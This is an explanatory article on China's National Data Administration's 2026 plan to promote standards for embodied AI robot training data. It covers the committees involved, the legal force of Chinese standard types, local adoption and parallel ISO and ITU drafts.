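# China's planned standards for embodied AI data

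## What the National Data Administration announced

In September 2026, China's National Data Administration (NDA), the central agency responsible for the country's data resources and infrastructure, said it would promote standards for embodied AI data. Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot. Developers train it largely on camera and sensor recordings of robots or people doing physical tasks. Many Chinese companies, research institutes and local governments now produce these recordings, and robot makers who buy them complain that quality varies between suppliers.

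The announcement came out of a meeting on 10 September, chaired by Liu Liehong, the NDA's director and party secretary. The agency published a short account on its website on 13 September. *国家数据局局长刘烈宏主持召开具身智能座谈会* (2026), a full reprint in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻, lists nine participating organisations. The research institutes were the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. The companies were the e-commerce group JD.com, the robot developers Galaxea (星海图) and X Square Robot (自变量), the simulation and data company Lightwheel (光轮智能) and a smaller firm, Shendu Jizhi (深度机智). The other two were the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center and a humanoid robot data training centre in Shijingshan, a district of Beijing. NDA deputy director Xia Bing and the head of the agency's department for digital technology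 and infrastructure also attended.

Several of these organisations have a direct interest in what a standard would look like. *具身智能数据“狂飙”，但还未完全实现模型验证* (2026), published by the business news service Yicai (第一财经) the day before the meeting, reported that the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center wants to build a dataset of a million hours, and that Galaxea, Lightwheel and JD.com are pursuing similar goals. A company with that much data in its own format would presumably want the national format to resemble it. The published list includes no standards institute and nobody from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which runs its own standards committees for AI and for humanoid robots.

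### Embodied AI, robot data and standards

Chinese sources use the term "embodied intelligence" (具身智能). In *具身智能的关键挑战和技术*, a review for a Chinese science-funding journal, 郝, 汤 and 郑 define it as a mode of intelligence in which an agent interacts with its surroundings in real time through its own body, sensors and actuators, and learns from perceiving and acting. Unlike a chatbot, which produces words, such a system chooses actions that can change the real world. The three researchers count the difficulty of collecting good data among the field's main obstacles, along with building and optimising models. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *China's Embodied AI*, use a definition broad enough to include drones and vehicles, and describe embodied AI as a way China hopes to reach artificial general intelligence. The organisations that the NDA invited work mostly on robots, particularly humanoid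 ones.

That industry has grown quickly. Chinese manufacturers shipped more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, or 97 percent of the world total, according to 中国青年报's *具身智能训练场 机器人“上课”忙* (2026), and MIIT expects that full-year output may pass 100,000. The central government listed embodied AI as a strategic future industry in its 2026 Government Work Report, the yearly statement of policy priorities, according to an article on the Fujian government's website (2026). However, data that would teach these robots to do useful work are scarce, and the NDA's statement starts from the demand for such data.

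Suppose a developer wants a two-armed robot to fold a towel. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset controls the arms remotely, which is called teleoperation. The operator makes the robot pick up two corners of the towel, lay them on the opposite two and smooth the cloth. Meanwhile, the robot's cameras film the table, sensors in its joints measure their angles many times a second, and the grippers measure their squeezing force. A computer stores this data with the operator's commands, a written instruction such as "fold the towel in half", and a note on whether the fold succeeded. The complete record of one attempt is an episode, so a second attempt with the towel lying crooked makes a second episode. The time-ordered series of states and actions within an episode is the trajectory. If three cameras each take 30 pictures a second, one forty-second fold yields 3,600 pictures.

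In the simplest kind of training, the model receives the pictures, joint readings and instruction from one moment of an episode and predicts the operator's next command. The developer adjusts the model over thousands of episodes until its predictions are close to the operator's commands. This only works if the parts of the record are synchronized. A picture of the gripper above the towel must be paired with the command that lowered the gripper, not one from half a second later. 东方财富网's *数据局座谈会要求摸清“用数需求” 物理AI爆发前数采环节或先行* (2026) describes the general requirement as linking five things: the task instruction, the observation of the surroundings, the state of the robot, the control action and the result. Developers of text models could gather much of their material from the internet, but data such as the force with which a hand holds a towel can't be downloaded.

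*破题具身智能“数据荒” 北京中关村机器人“训练基地”揭秘* (牛, 裴 and colleagues, 2026) describes how a training centre in Beijing's Haidian district collects such records. Workers there steer robots that take goods from copies of supermarket shelves, and the system saves the force and joint angles after each successful grasp. For finer work, a person wears gloves with three-millimetre markers and pressure sensors instead of steering a robot, and the system records how far each finger bends, where it touches the object and how firmly it grips. Staff then use time codes to align those readings with video from the wearer's viewpoint and from an external one.

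Someone who receives a thousand towel episodes from another laboratory has to know what the numbers mean. A joint reading of 1.5 is a bend of about 86 degrees if measured in radians, but almost no bend if measured in degrees. A gripper value of 0 may mean fully open or fully shut. A technical standard is a written specification that settles such matters in advance, so that producers and users do not have to settle them for every delivery. It can fix the layout of the files, the labels that annotators attach, or how much error a buyer should tolerate. China already had one such document when the NDA made its announcement. *标准赋能向新而行具身智能领域国家标准发布* (章 and 戚, 2026) reported on 12 September that the standards authority had recently approved GB/Z 218.1-2026, national guidance on the quality of embodied AI data from the real world.

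The government set up the NDA in 2023 under the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning body. The World Economic Forum's *National Data Administration* lists its tasks as coordinating data infrastructure and the sharing, development and use of data resources, regulating the digital economy, and carrying out a national big data strategy. The NDA works mainly to get more data into economic use, while the Cyberspace Administration of China does most of the policing of privacy and data security. English-language reports tend to call the NDA China's data regulator, which can therefore mislead. The NDA influences standards partly through TC609, the national committee for data standards, which the head of the NDA chairs.

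### The three commitments

The NDA said in general terms that it would follow industry trends and strengthen planning and guidance. More specifically, it said it would promote the development of embodied AI data standards, guide local data authorities in related work, and support companies that invest more in data.

The agency did not say whether the standards would cover file formats, labelling rules, quality thresholds, the description that accompanies a recording, or all of these. Several of the robot makers that 第一财经 interviewed in the days before the meeting called the data on the market uneven. The interviewees attributed this partly to differing collection standards and partly to differences in staff skill. Zhang Yufeng, the founder of the robotics company Wujie Dongli (无界动力), gave the example of recordings made without a robot, for which suppliers calculate the positions of the finger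 joints afterwards. He said some suppliers do this much more precisely than others, which affects training. Xi Yue, a co-founder of the robot maker Robotera (星动纪元), said the company gives its suppliers its own collection standard and format before they begin.

Robotera's practice shows that companies can trade robot data without a national standard, but each buyer has to write a specification and each supplier has to work to several of them. A common standard could save that duplicated effort and the cost of converting old recordings for a new customer. Resolving Zhang's complaint would take something more demanding than a common format, since a file can follow the right format and still contain badly estimated finger positions.

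The NDA will guide "local data systems" (地方数据系统) to carry out the work "in an orderly manner" (有序). A "system" here is a hierarchy of government offices, in this case the data bureaus of provinces and cities. The NDA had already urged restraint in its April 2026 draft plan for industry datasets, which told regions setting up data-labelling zones not to rush in all at once or duplicate one another's low-level facilities. Local governments have also backed many of the country's training grounds, where robots practise and companies record them. *China's data regulator plans standards for embodied AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 are in operation. A central agency has reason to want some order when so many sites open within a short time, though the September text gives no instruction to any particular province.

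The promise on company spending is the warmest in tone and the least detailed. The NDA will "actively support" (积极支持) companies in raising their investment in data, but it mentioned no subsidy, tax relief, loan or purchase. The April draft suggests which instruments it may have in mind. In that draft, the NDA wanted state-owned enterprises, government departments and AI companies to budget for data purchases, local governments to arrange procurement funds, and dataset owners to try using their datasets as loan collateral. It also wanted to cultivate a "market consensus" on paying for data. The agency would mostly like buyers to pay, starting with public bodies.

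### "At an appropriate time"

The NDA said it would promote the building of embodied AI data standards "at an appropriate time" (适时推动具身智能数据标准建设), which is not an outright promise of standards. 适时 could also be translated as "in due course" or "when the time is right". Chinese-language outlets kept the word, which appears in the headline of Yicai's (第一财经) *国家数据局：适时推动具身智能数据标准建设，积极支持企业加大数据投入* (2026) and in the first sentence of *國家數據局擬推動具身智能數據標準建設*, from the Hong Kong paper 信報.

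The English coverage dropped it. Stan, writing for the technology site The Next Web, reported that the agency "will develop standards" and, crediting Bloomberg, that it "will write" them. ChinaTechNews' *National Data Administration Convenes High-Level Symposium to Shape the Future* (2026) used "will roll out". These versions replace an open date with a settled intention and make the agency the author of the standards rather than their promoter. The second change matters because promoting the building of standards (推动标准建设) can mean no more than encouraging committees and companies to draft them. Someone reading only the English coverage could reasonably expect an NDA standard for robot data to be on its way, but the Chinese text does not support that.

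The choice of adverb looks deliberate. In the same sentence, the NDA describes support for company spending as "active" but leaves work on standards until the time is right. Its April draft had proposed to "accelerate" national standards on the formats, types, labelling and quality evaluation of datasets in general, so the agency showed less urgency about robot data in the autumn than it had about datasets as a whole in the spring.

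The NDA did not explain the difference. One plausible reason is that data collection methods are still changing. Analysts at Sinolink Securities, cited by 东方财富网, say the technology has not yet converged, and one of the executives in the 第一财经 report conceded that there is no settled view of what high-quality robot data is. A standard set too early could tie the industry to grippers, sensors or file layouts that developers abandon a year later, while one set too late would come after millions of hours of data had been recorded in incompatible ways. The phrase "at an appropriate time" leaves the agency free to weigh those risks, though it may only reflect official caution after a single meeting.

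The statement gives no timetable, list of planned standards, budget or drafting body. Without a list, a company about to equip a recording site cannot tell which of its choices a future standard might affect. The lack of a named drafting body matters because other parts of the government are active in the same field. In late August, NDRC spokesperson Li Chao said at a press conference that the commission would develop training grounds for embodied AI and establish common technical standards, according to MLex, a regulatory news service. Within about two weeks, the commission and the data agency under it had both mentioned standards for embodied AI, but neither had said publicly how they would divide the work between themselves or with MIIT.

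### How the agency came to this point

Liu had been interested in robot data for more than a year. On 19 June 2025 the director visited two robot companies, Reeman Intelligent Technology and Galaxy Universal Robots, and said the agency would give priority to high-quality datasets for embodied AI and help companies make their data more standardised and practical, according to the news item *Liu Liehong* (2025).

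On 15 April 2026, the National Data Administration (NDA) followed with a broader policy document, a draft of its *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026). The public had until 22 April to comment, and the final version came out on 8 June. The NDA defines a high-quality dataset as a collection of processed industry data that developers can use directly to train AI models and that measurably improves the models' performance. In the draft, "industrial" covers fields from farming and health care to meteorology and tourism.

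In the draft, the NDA named embodied AI as one of a handful of "innovative fields" in which it wants datasets sooner, alongside intelligent driving, biomanufacturing, ocean technology and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and air taxis. In a later passage, it said robot datasets should cover physical interaction, perception of the surroundings and control of motion in key settings, and it encouraged the use of simulation and synthetic data to enlarge the supply. It also asked for early planning of datasets for world models, AI systems that predict how a scene will change.

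The passage on standards is more concrete than anything in the September statement. In addition to the standards already mentioned, on formats, types, labelling and quality evaluation, the NDA encouraged industries and localities to write standards for their own key fields in coordination with the national ones. It also wanted the standards tried out in use, and it proposed that evaluators work with uniform tools so that a dataset that passes once is recognized as having passed nationwide. Embodied AI is one of the plan's fields, so a robot data standard would be a sector standard beneath the general ones. On that reading, the September statement applied an existing policy to one more sector.

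The plan sets targets for the end of 2028 but gives no figures. By then China should have "a number of" datasets proven in use, typical applications, innovative data companies with trained staff, and standards and tools for building datasets. Almost any progress would meet such loose targets. Some local governments have set more exact ones. Shandong province, for example, wants about two specialised datasets in each of 16 sectors by the end of 2026, and 50 datasets in total by the end of 2027.

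Liu spoke at the World Intelligence Expo on 31 May, between the draft and the final plan. According to Xinhua's *National Data Administration* (2026), Liu called high-quality datasets a key foundation for the loop of perception, decision and action in embodied AI, and said that a robot's ability to adapt to real surroundings depends on training data from several senses, including sight, touch and sound. Liu proposed "robust data engineering", meaning systematic work on how organisations build and maintain such data. Liu did not mention standards in the reported remarks on robots.

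In late August, the NDA met seven private firms from the AI, computing and data sectors. According to MLex's *China data regulator weighs industry proposals on AI, data infrastructure* (2026), the firms asked for public data infrastructure for embodied AI, common data standards, and rules for measuring tokens, the units AI companies use to count and bill the text their models process. Liu replied on 29 August that the agency would consider proposals for better policy support, more opportunities to test applications, and shared data infrastructure.

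The industry's request came before the regulator's statement, but the two are less closely linked than Stan suggests. Stan's story centers on the regulator delivering "exactly that" ten days after industry asked. Liu spoke twelve days before the September meeting and fifteen before the statement appeared; ten days is the gap between the MLex report and the meeting. The MLex summary connects embodied AI to the request for infrastructure and presents common data standards as a general demand. The September statement doesn't mention public data infrastructure, so it left unanswered the one request that specifically concerned robots. The NDA had also put dataset standards into its draft plan in April, long before the seven firms spoke. Their request may well have helped bring robot data onto the agenda, but it did not create the policy.

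### From October to December 2026

On 27 October the NDA returned to datasets, though not specifically to robot data standards, when it gathered the people in charge of its data-labelling pilots in Beijing. Labelling means adding descriptions to raw data for a model to learn from, for example marking where the grasp of the towel begins and ends in a video. The agency had announced in August that 32 cities would join the first seven, and the 39 are to cover embodied AI among other fields, according to news items that appeared beside 证券时报's *国家数据局局长刘烈宏主持召开具身智能座谈会*.

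The agency set three tasks for the pilots at the October meeting, according to 每日经济新闻's *国家数据局召开数据标注先行先试工作座谈会 推进高质量数据集建设“以需定供”“以用促建* (2026), published on the 31st. They should survey which datasets the companies around them need, now and later, and map that demand. They should judge their work by its results in actual applications. They should also keep registering labelled datasets in the national dataset management system, where the NDA will track what happens to those that pass a quality evaluation.

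By August, the NDA had counted more than 126,000 high-quality datasets in China across all fields, totaling over 1,815 petabytes. The national registration system, which opened in April, had published a little over 1,700 of them, or between one and two percent. If most datasets stay unregistered, the agency will have little evidence of which formats their owners use.

A second meeting followed on 28 October with the large companies that the NDA has chosen to lead dataset building in their supply chains. The agency told them to find out what data AI developers need, starting with their own requirements and then asking suppliers and customers. 东方财富网, which reported the meeting, also reported that a new company, the National Data Group, had formally opened on 20 October. The accounts of the two October meetings include neither a schedule for a robot data standard nor the name of a drafter. The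 emphasis had moved to finding out what users want before building datasets, which is compatible with issuing a standard later, at the "appropriate time".

In early December, Beijing's municipal economy and information technology bureau took a more specific step, issuing an action plan for industrial data covering 2026 to 2028. 第一财经's *北京：加快具身智能商业落地 打造国家级人形机器人数据训练场和具身数据开源平台* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that the bureau intends to create a national-level training ground for humanoid robot data and an open platform for sharing embodied AI data. The datasets will cover movement trajectories, touch and sequences of operations, for use in manufacturing, warehousing and care. Two of the organisations that met with Liu in September, the innovation centre and the Shijingshan training centre, are in Beijing. The platform will need a common format as soon as more than one organisation contributes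 to it, whether or not the NDA has settled on a national one by then.

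## Who writes the standards and what force they have

The NDA named no drafting body in September. On 10 November 2026, at a "standards week" in Xiamen, TC609 formally set up a working group to draft standards for embodied AI data. The state broadcaster CCTV reported this in a short text that Yicai carried as *算力总规模位居世界第二 我国推进具身智能等领域数据标准制定* (2026). TC609 set up four more groups on the same day, for weather, health, electricity and commerce data. By then, other bodies had already issued at least four national or industry documents on embodied AI data, none of which is legally binding.

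### The kinds of standard

China's Standardization Law, revised in 2017, distinguishes national, industry, local, association and company standards. Only mandatory national standards, coded GB, bind everyone. A company may not make, sell or import a product that does not meet one. The state reserves them for matters such as health, safety, national security and the environment.

Recommended national standards have the code GB/T, where the T stands for *tuijian*, "recommended". The same authority approves them, but companies decide whether to use them. GB/Z documents, where the Z stands for *zhidao*, "guidance", have even less force. The authorities use them when a technology needs some direction but is still changing too much for a full standard. Suppliers are not required to follow GB/Z 218.1-2026, which covers the quality of real-world robot data.

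Ministries approve industry standards, which are also voluntary. Each standard's prefix shows its industry. YD/T is for communications and SJ/T is for electronics, both under MIIT. By law, industry standards are meant for subjects that have no recommended national standard. Trade associations and learned societies can publish association standards, with codes beginning T/, for their members and anyone else who wants to use them.

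News reports often fail to distinguish these ranks. Huawei Cloud's *具身智能有了国家标准* (2026), a promotional article, calls two GB/Z documents the field's first national standards and says companies now have a standard to follow. *具身智能标准落地 数据质量成新胜负手* (2026), on the investor site 中财网, calls YD/T 6771 "national-level", though it is a ministry's recommended standard on dataset quality.

Mandatory standards on safety and privacy may eventually cover robot data. Yin Chengxin, who heads development planning in the secretariat of TC8, MIIT's committee for humanoid robots, told the newspaper 中国电子报 that the committee had started preparatory research on several mandatory national standards, and listed data privacy among the risks they should address (杨, 2026). Mandatory standards for AI software are already under way. In a 2026 notice, the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), the national standards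 authority, ordered work on 29 mandatory standards, including basic safety requirements for AI agents (国家标准委, 2026). A mandatory file format for robot recordings seems much less likely, since a badly labelled recording doesn't directly endanger anyone.

### From proposal to publication

A national standard begins as a proposal to a technical committee, a standing body of experts responsible for one field. If the committee supports the proposal and SAC accepts it, SAC puts the project in one of its periodic plans. The seventh batch of recommended standards in 2026 had 397 projects, 300 of them new and the rest revisions, according to 国家标准委.

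*2026年第五批推荐性国家标准计划项目汇总表* (2026), from the Standardization Administration of China (SAC, 国家标准委), lists each project's plan number, time allowed, responsible committee and drafting organisations, and whether the standard is new or a revision. For example, SAC allowed 12 months for a standard on radio data exchange and 15 for one on testing damage in nuclear materials. On similar terms, a robot data standard would take a year or more from project approval to completion.

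The drafters then write a text, and the committee asks outsiders for comments. The drafters revise the text and submit it for technical review. If it passes, SAC and its parent body, the State Administration for Market Regulation, approve, number and publish it. The authority can order changes or let a project lapse at several of these points, so an entry in the plan does not guarantee a standard.

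The AI subcommittee of TC28, the information technology committee, handled GB/Z 218.1. Huawei Cloud says it led the drafting together with the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a state institute under MIIT, Humanoid Robot (Shanghai) Co., the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center and Beijing University of Technology. More than 50 organisations, including the Zhejiang Institute of Quality Sciences, helped draft this document and its companion, GB/Z 220, which covers platforms that generate robot data. GB/Z 218.1 took effect on the day of publication, according to the Zhejiang institute's account by 章 and 戚. The document is voluntary, so companies need no transition period.

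Huawei Cloud, one of the leading drafters, sells CloudRobo, a platform that synthesises and labels robot data and trains models on them. Huawei Cloud says CloudRobo is the technical foundation of its contributions to the standards. The Shanghai humanoid robot centre also built its data collection platform on CloudRobo, and Huawei presents that platform as an example of GB/Z 220 in practice. Huawei Cloud therefore helped specify what a data platform should do while selling one that does it. This is common in standards work, because the companies with relevant experience usually have relevant products, and 50 other drafters had a chance to object. However, competitors whose platforms work differently have more to change to follow the standards.

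*从“采得多”到“用得上”* (2026), by the research outfit 摩根商研所, makes the same point about standards in general: companies that help draft them can make their own way of recording data the default, and the others must learn it or pay for conversion. That probably explains why so many robot makers take on unpaid drafting work.

Industry standards follow a similar path inside a ministry. MIIT publishes a list of proposed projects for comment before drafting starts. The March 2025 list, 工业和信息化部's *2025年第三批行业标准制修订计划（征求意见稿）* (2025), opens with a section on AI. The first industry standard for embodied AI, YD/T 6770, took effect on 1 June 2026 and covers how to test robots, not how to record data. CAICT, the state research institute that supplies much of MIIT's expertise on AI, drafted it with more than 40 other organisations, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Landmark Yardstick for Embodied AI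 Released* (2026).

Associations have fewer layers of approval, and Shanghai's AI industry association issued a guide to building collections of robot training data, *具身智能语料库建设导则* (2024), on 16 November. The guide took effect two days later, almost two years before GB/Z 218.1. Its drafters included Galaxea, which later attended the NDA's September meeting, and AgiBot, one of China's largest humanoid robot makers.

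A later Shanghai project took longer. According to the drafting notes to *具身智能数据评测方法* (2025), a proposed standard for evaluating embodied AI data, the association formed a working group on 25 April 2025 and spent May and June on research, workshops and written feedback. It released a draft for comment by November. The drafters included Humanoid Robot (Shanghai) Co. and the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, which also co-led GB/Z 218.1. Because the same organisations write at both levels, ideas can move easily from an association's text into a national one, but a small circle of companies also gets several chances to shape the rules.

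On the cover of *人形机器人数据集质量评价* (2025), a draft on the quality of humanoid robot datasets, the association also asks commenters to disclose any relevant patents they know of. If a standard required a patented method, such as one for aligning touch readings with video, the patent's owner could charge everyone who followed the standard.

### The committees and their overlaps

TC609 treats robot recordings as one kind of data among many. It dates from October 2024. The NDA supervises it, and CESI runs its secretariat. SAC/TC609 (2025), a November presentation, shows 88 members, six working groups on topics such as data governance and data infrastructure, and six application groups for particular industries. None of those groups dealt with robots.

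The government's *国家数据标准体系建设指南* (2024), which guides TC609's work, makes standards for training datasets one branch of its section on data resources and divides them into collection and processing, labelling, and synthesis. The government wanted at least 30 basic national standards across the whole data field by the end of 2026. Robot data fit into this scheme without a new category, but the plan describes the branch as serving large models and does not mention machines that move.

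SESEC (2026), a European project that monitors Chinese standardisation, reports that TC609 resolved at its plenary meeting on 5 January to develop at least 80 national standards and technical documents in 2026, including at least 30 priority standards. The NDA's deputy director, Xia Bing, chaired the meeting. The committee had developed 48 in 2025. According to a later CCTV text, reproduced in 36Kr's *To promote the development of artificial intelligence, China is proactively laying out*, TC609 aimed to publish, not just develop, at least 30 priority standards and wanted international bodies to accept two or three projects.

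The January plan also contained TC609's first pledge on embodied AI, which was to launch standards research for it and other emerging fields, including software agents for data infrastructure and high-quality datasets. This was a weaker commitment than the one for basic terminology, where TC609 promised to speed up the writing of standards. SESEC's *SAC/TC609 Sets Four Strategic Priorities for 2026 Data Standardization* (2026) reports that Liu Liehong praised the growing volume and quality of the committee's output when he opened its spring standards week on 18 May. Within one year, TC609 and the NDA moved from research to promoting standards "at an appropriate time", and then to founding a drafting group.

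The group's first product may well be a technical document rather than a national standard. TC609 prefers to start with technical documents when needs are urgent or a field is still exploratory, and robot data meet both conditions. By November 2025, TC609 had 59 such documents under way and had issued 26, four of them on high-quality datasets. A technical document would let the group publish sooner and correct mistakes before the text goes into a GB/T standard.

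MIIT has two committees of its own. It set up TC1, for AI, at the end of 2024, and CAICT runs the secretariat. TC1's field includes datasets, large models and testing. CAICT also led the drafting of YD/T 6771, on quality requirements and evaluation methods for embodied AI datasets, which took effect on 1 November 2026. GB/Z 218.1 had been in force since September at the latest, so two documents on robot data quality were already in effect when TC609 founded its group.

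The ministry created TC8 in December 2025 for humanoid robots and embodied AI. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, and AgiBot co-founder Peng Zhihui are vice-chairs, as Yang and Guo (2026), in *China introduces a standard framework for humanoid and embodied intelligence*, report. At the end of February 2026, TC8 published a standard system, which is a map of the standards that the committee considers necessary rather than a standard itself. It has six parts:

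- foundations common to the whole field
- brain-inspired and intelligent computing
- limbs and components
- complete machines and systems
- applications
- safety and ethics

None of the parts is dedicated to data. The recordings that train a robot's model seem to belong under intelligent computing, but a labelled recording of a towel task also depends on the robot's joints and sensors, which the third part covers, and on the task itself, which falls under applications. TC8 divided its first six working groups in the same way. By the summer, the secretariat had recognised the problem. Yin told Yang that the existing groups left a gap in standards for the full life cycle of the data, and that a new group would cover its collection, management and use.

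TC8 founded that group, WG7, at its standards week in Shaoxing on 15–17 July, as 江 reported in *聚焦人形机器人与具身智能，这场会议在浙江召开* (2026). NavInfo, a company best known for digital car maps, leads the group, with its chief executive Cheng Peng as head, according to Internet Info Agency's *NavInfo Leads Development of Humanoid Robot Data Standards* (2026). The group is meant to develop a unified framework of data standards for the industry. JD.com and X Square Robot both gave talks in Shaoxing and took part in the NDA's meeting two months later. 摩根商研所 also calls TC609's new group WG7, so the label can refer to two groups under different parts of the government with almost the same job.

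TC28, the committee behind the GB/Z documents, is older and much broader. According to SESEC's *Summary of China's SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026* (2026), more than 2,000 experts attended its plenary and standards week from 29 May to 9 June 2026, and the head of SAC and a vice minister of MIIT spoke at the opening. In March 2026, the secretariat of TC260, the national cybersecurity committee, published *工业具身智能安全标准化研究* (2026), a research report on security standards for embodied AI in factories, which has no force as a standard.

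| Body | Document or project | Latest known status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC28 | GB/Z 218.1-2026, quality of real-world data | In force by 12 September 2026 | 章 and 戚 |
| TC28 | GB/Z 220-2026, data generation platforms | Issued by 24 September 2026 | Huawei Cloud |
| Huawei Cloud, CESI and others | National standard on building data training grounds | In preparation, 24 September 2026 | Huawei Cloud |
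| MIIT | SJ/T 12250-2026, data collection | Issued in the first half of 2026 | Huawei Cloud |
| MIIT, drafting led by CAICT | YD/T 6771-2026, dataset quality | In force since 1 November 2026 | 摩根商研所 |
| MIIT | Industry standard on data generation systems | Approved, reported 17 November 2026 | 钛媒体 |
| TC8, data working group | Framework of industry data standards | Group founded July 2026 | Internet Info Agency |
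| TC609 | Seven general standards for high-quality datasets | Drafted by May 2026 | 36Kr |
| TC609, embodied AI group | Embodied AI data standards | Group founded 10 November 2026 | Yicai |
| Shanghai AI industry association | T/SAIAS 018-2024, building data collections | In force since 18 November 2024 | The association |
| Shanghai AI industry association | Standards on dataset quality and data evaluation | Drafts for comment, April and November 2025 | The association |

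Two pairs of documents cover nearly the same subjects. GB/Z 218.1 and YD/T 6771 both deal with data quality. GB/Z 220 sets requirements for data generation platforms, and 钛媒体's *工信部批准《人工智能 关键基础技术 具身智能数据生成系统技术要求》等274项行业标准* (2026) reports that MIIT approved an industry standard for data generation "systems" in November. The law permits this overlap because a guidance document is not a recommended national standard, so an industry standard can still be issued. A company that wants to comply with both documents in a pair has to check whether their requirements match.

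CESI is well placed to limit contradictions because it runs TC609's secretariat, co-led the two GB/Z documents and gave technical support to the cybersecurity committee's report. No such link is visible between TC609 and CAICT's drafting work at MIIT. If TC609's group eventually produces a GB/T standard on robot datasets, there would be little legal reason for a separate industry standard on the same subject. MIIT and the NDA therefore have a reason to agree beforehand on who writes what.

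### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

The simplest way to make a recommended standard binding is to put it in a contract. If a buyer writes "data must meet YD/T 6771" into an order, the supplier has to meet it. Recommended standards can also apply under article 511 of the Civil Code when the parties have not agreed clearly on quality and cannot settle the question in other ways. In that case the mandatory national standard applies or, if there is none, the recommended national standard, and failing that, the industry standard. A seller of robot recordings could therefore be held to YD/T 6771 in a dispute over a vague contract. Article 511 does not list guidance documents such as GB/Z 218.1, so their position is weaker.

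The central government wants public bodies to make more use of voluntary standards. In October 2025, Premier Li Qiang led a State Council study session that called for citing them in industrial policies, government procurement and bidding, according to SAC/TC609's presentation. Once a standard is cited this way, a company that wants public money or public customers has to comply with it, even if it is labelled voluntary.

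Cities have begun to do this with robot data, but unevenly. Wuxi is building a city-wide dataset that aims to collect a million hours of data from a thousand companies, and it uses the guidance document GB/Z 218.1 as its quality benchmark. Huawei Cloud, whose platform runs the project, says that Wuxi has connected more than 150,000 hours of data and signed service contracts for over 40,000. This is the clearest case so far of the document shaping what suppliers must deliver. However, the account comes from Huawei, which helped write the document and profits from the project, and Huawei does not say whether Wuxi rejects data that fall short.

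Beijing's economy and information technology bureau (北京市经济和信息化局) instead publishes lists of datasets that organisations want, with the quality they expect. In its *2026年第三批高质量数据集需求清单* (2026), one entry for robot and human recordings requires labels to be 99 percent accurate and faces to be masked. An entry in an earlier list, *高质量数据集需求清单*, limits the time difference between sensor clocks to 16 milliseconds. These entries set their own requirements instead of citing a standard, so suppliers have to read each one as a separate specification. The bureau could easily replace many of these specifications with a reference to YD/T 6771, now that it is in force.

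Subsidies could work in the same way. 摩根商研所 reports that Xuanwu, a district of Nanjing, pays suppliers 10 percent of the value of the embodied AI datasets they sell through its market, up to 5 million yuan per company a year. The account mentions no standard as a condition. If the district added one, a supplier with 50 million yuan in annual sales through the market would lose 5 million yuan a year by not following it.

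Certification lets customers ask for proof that a product meets a standard. On 25 August 2026, Hangzhou's market regulator launched a consortium that connects the writing of standards with testing, certification and trial production. 朱 reports in *人形机器人最缺一把“尺子”* (2026) that the consortium developed 76 test methods during its trial run, and that it cooperates with foreign certifiers such as TÜV Rheinland so that robots can meet requirements abroad. The consortium deals with finished robots more than recordings, but a factory that demands a certificate for a robot could later demand one for the data used to train it.

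A scheme without legal force can spread quickly, as identity numbers for humanoid robots have. *加速产业规模化 具身智能标准持续完善* (郭, 2026) reports that a new life-cycle standard gives every robot one unchangeable number from factory to scrapyard. By mid-August, the industry's management platform had issued numbers to more than 28,000 robots, according to the same issue of 中国电子报 that carried Yin's interview. That is equivalent to about half of the roughly 57,000 robots Chinese companies shipped in 2025 and the first half of 2026. But a number costs a manufacturer little, while changing how a recording site works can be very expensive. Yin said companies willingly adopt standards that solve a real problem, are practical and improve efficiency.

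The NDA can itself encourage the use of standards through the national register of datasets and the quality evaluations connected with it. Whichever standard supplies the evaluators' criteria becomes the entry requirement for suppliers who want a listing. TC609's January plan included training independent evaluators of dataset quality. According to SESEC, pilot projects for new standards would also count in annual performance assessments under the plan, which would presumably give the officials or organisations involved a career reason to show that a standard is in use. None of this makes registration compulsory, and the small share of datasets in the register suggests that most owners do not yet feel much pressure to register.

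### The drafts at ISO and the ITU

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a standard specifically for humanoid robot datasets, ISO 26264-1. It covers general requirements and is the first part of a planned series. Working group 16 of ISO's robotics committee, TC 299, is responsible for the project. *Humanoid robot datasets* (2026), from Germany's standards institute, DIN, dates the project's start to 9 January 2026, four days after TC609's plenary. DIN has set up a German committee to follow the project.

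ISO describes a framework for managing a dataset from planning until it is taken out of use, with requirements for quality, security and privacy throughout. It is meant for anyone who creates or manages data to train, select or evaluate models for humanoid robots in industry, services or medicine. Recordings from a single robot arm bolted to a bench would therefore fall outside the ISO text but within China's GB/Z 218.1. The ISO text is broader than GB/Z 218.1 in also covering matters beyond the quality of the recordings, such as deletion.

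By June the project had reached the stage of a working draft, which experts in the group can still change freely. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), who helped write the draft, argue in *Data Standards for Humanoid Robotics* that a dataset is useful only if it preserves the connections between robot body, action and task. The first author, Shaoshan Liu, has worked on embodied AI at a research institute in Shenzhen. Researchers based in China are therefore involved in the drafting, but this does not mean China leads the group, and DIN's entry does not name its convener. The draft still has to pass several rounds of comment and voting by national standards bodies. ISO normally allows up to three years for this, so the standard could be published as late as the beginning of 2029.

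The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, set up a focus group on embodied AI standards in February 2026. The group's third full meeting, held in Hangzhou on 13–16 October, was the first outside Geneva. Nearly 400 experts attended from 43 countries, including the United States, Britain and South Korea, according to *43国专家齐聚杭州 合力推进具身智能国际标准建设* (张 and 崔, 2026). A focus group cannot issue ITU standards. It explores a subject, with outsiders welcome to take part, and passes reports to the permanent study groups, which can issue standards.

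Chinese and international drafts are connected mainly through the organisations that write them. In April 2026, CAICT and others proposed that the ITU study group for smart cities start a project on evaluating the quality of data that service robots use when they reason and interact with people (ITU, *Proposed new work item*, 2026). CAICT also led the Chinese standard on dataset quality, YD/T 6771, and can apply that experience to both. The study group's members may still reject or rewrite the proposal.

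TC609 wants to turn more Chinese standards into international ones. According to SAC/TC609, its work corresponds to that of international groups for data management, smart cities and data for AI. The list does not include ISO's robotics committee, which is writing ISO 26264-1. TC8, which has also promised to take part in international work, is a more natural partner on robots but belongs to a different ministry. Officials in Beijing will have to coordinate the two Chinese committees if China wants its national and international standards on robot data to match.

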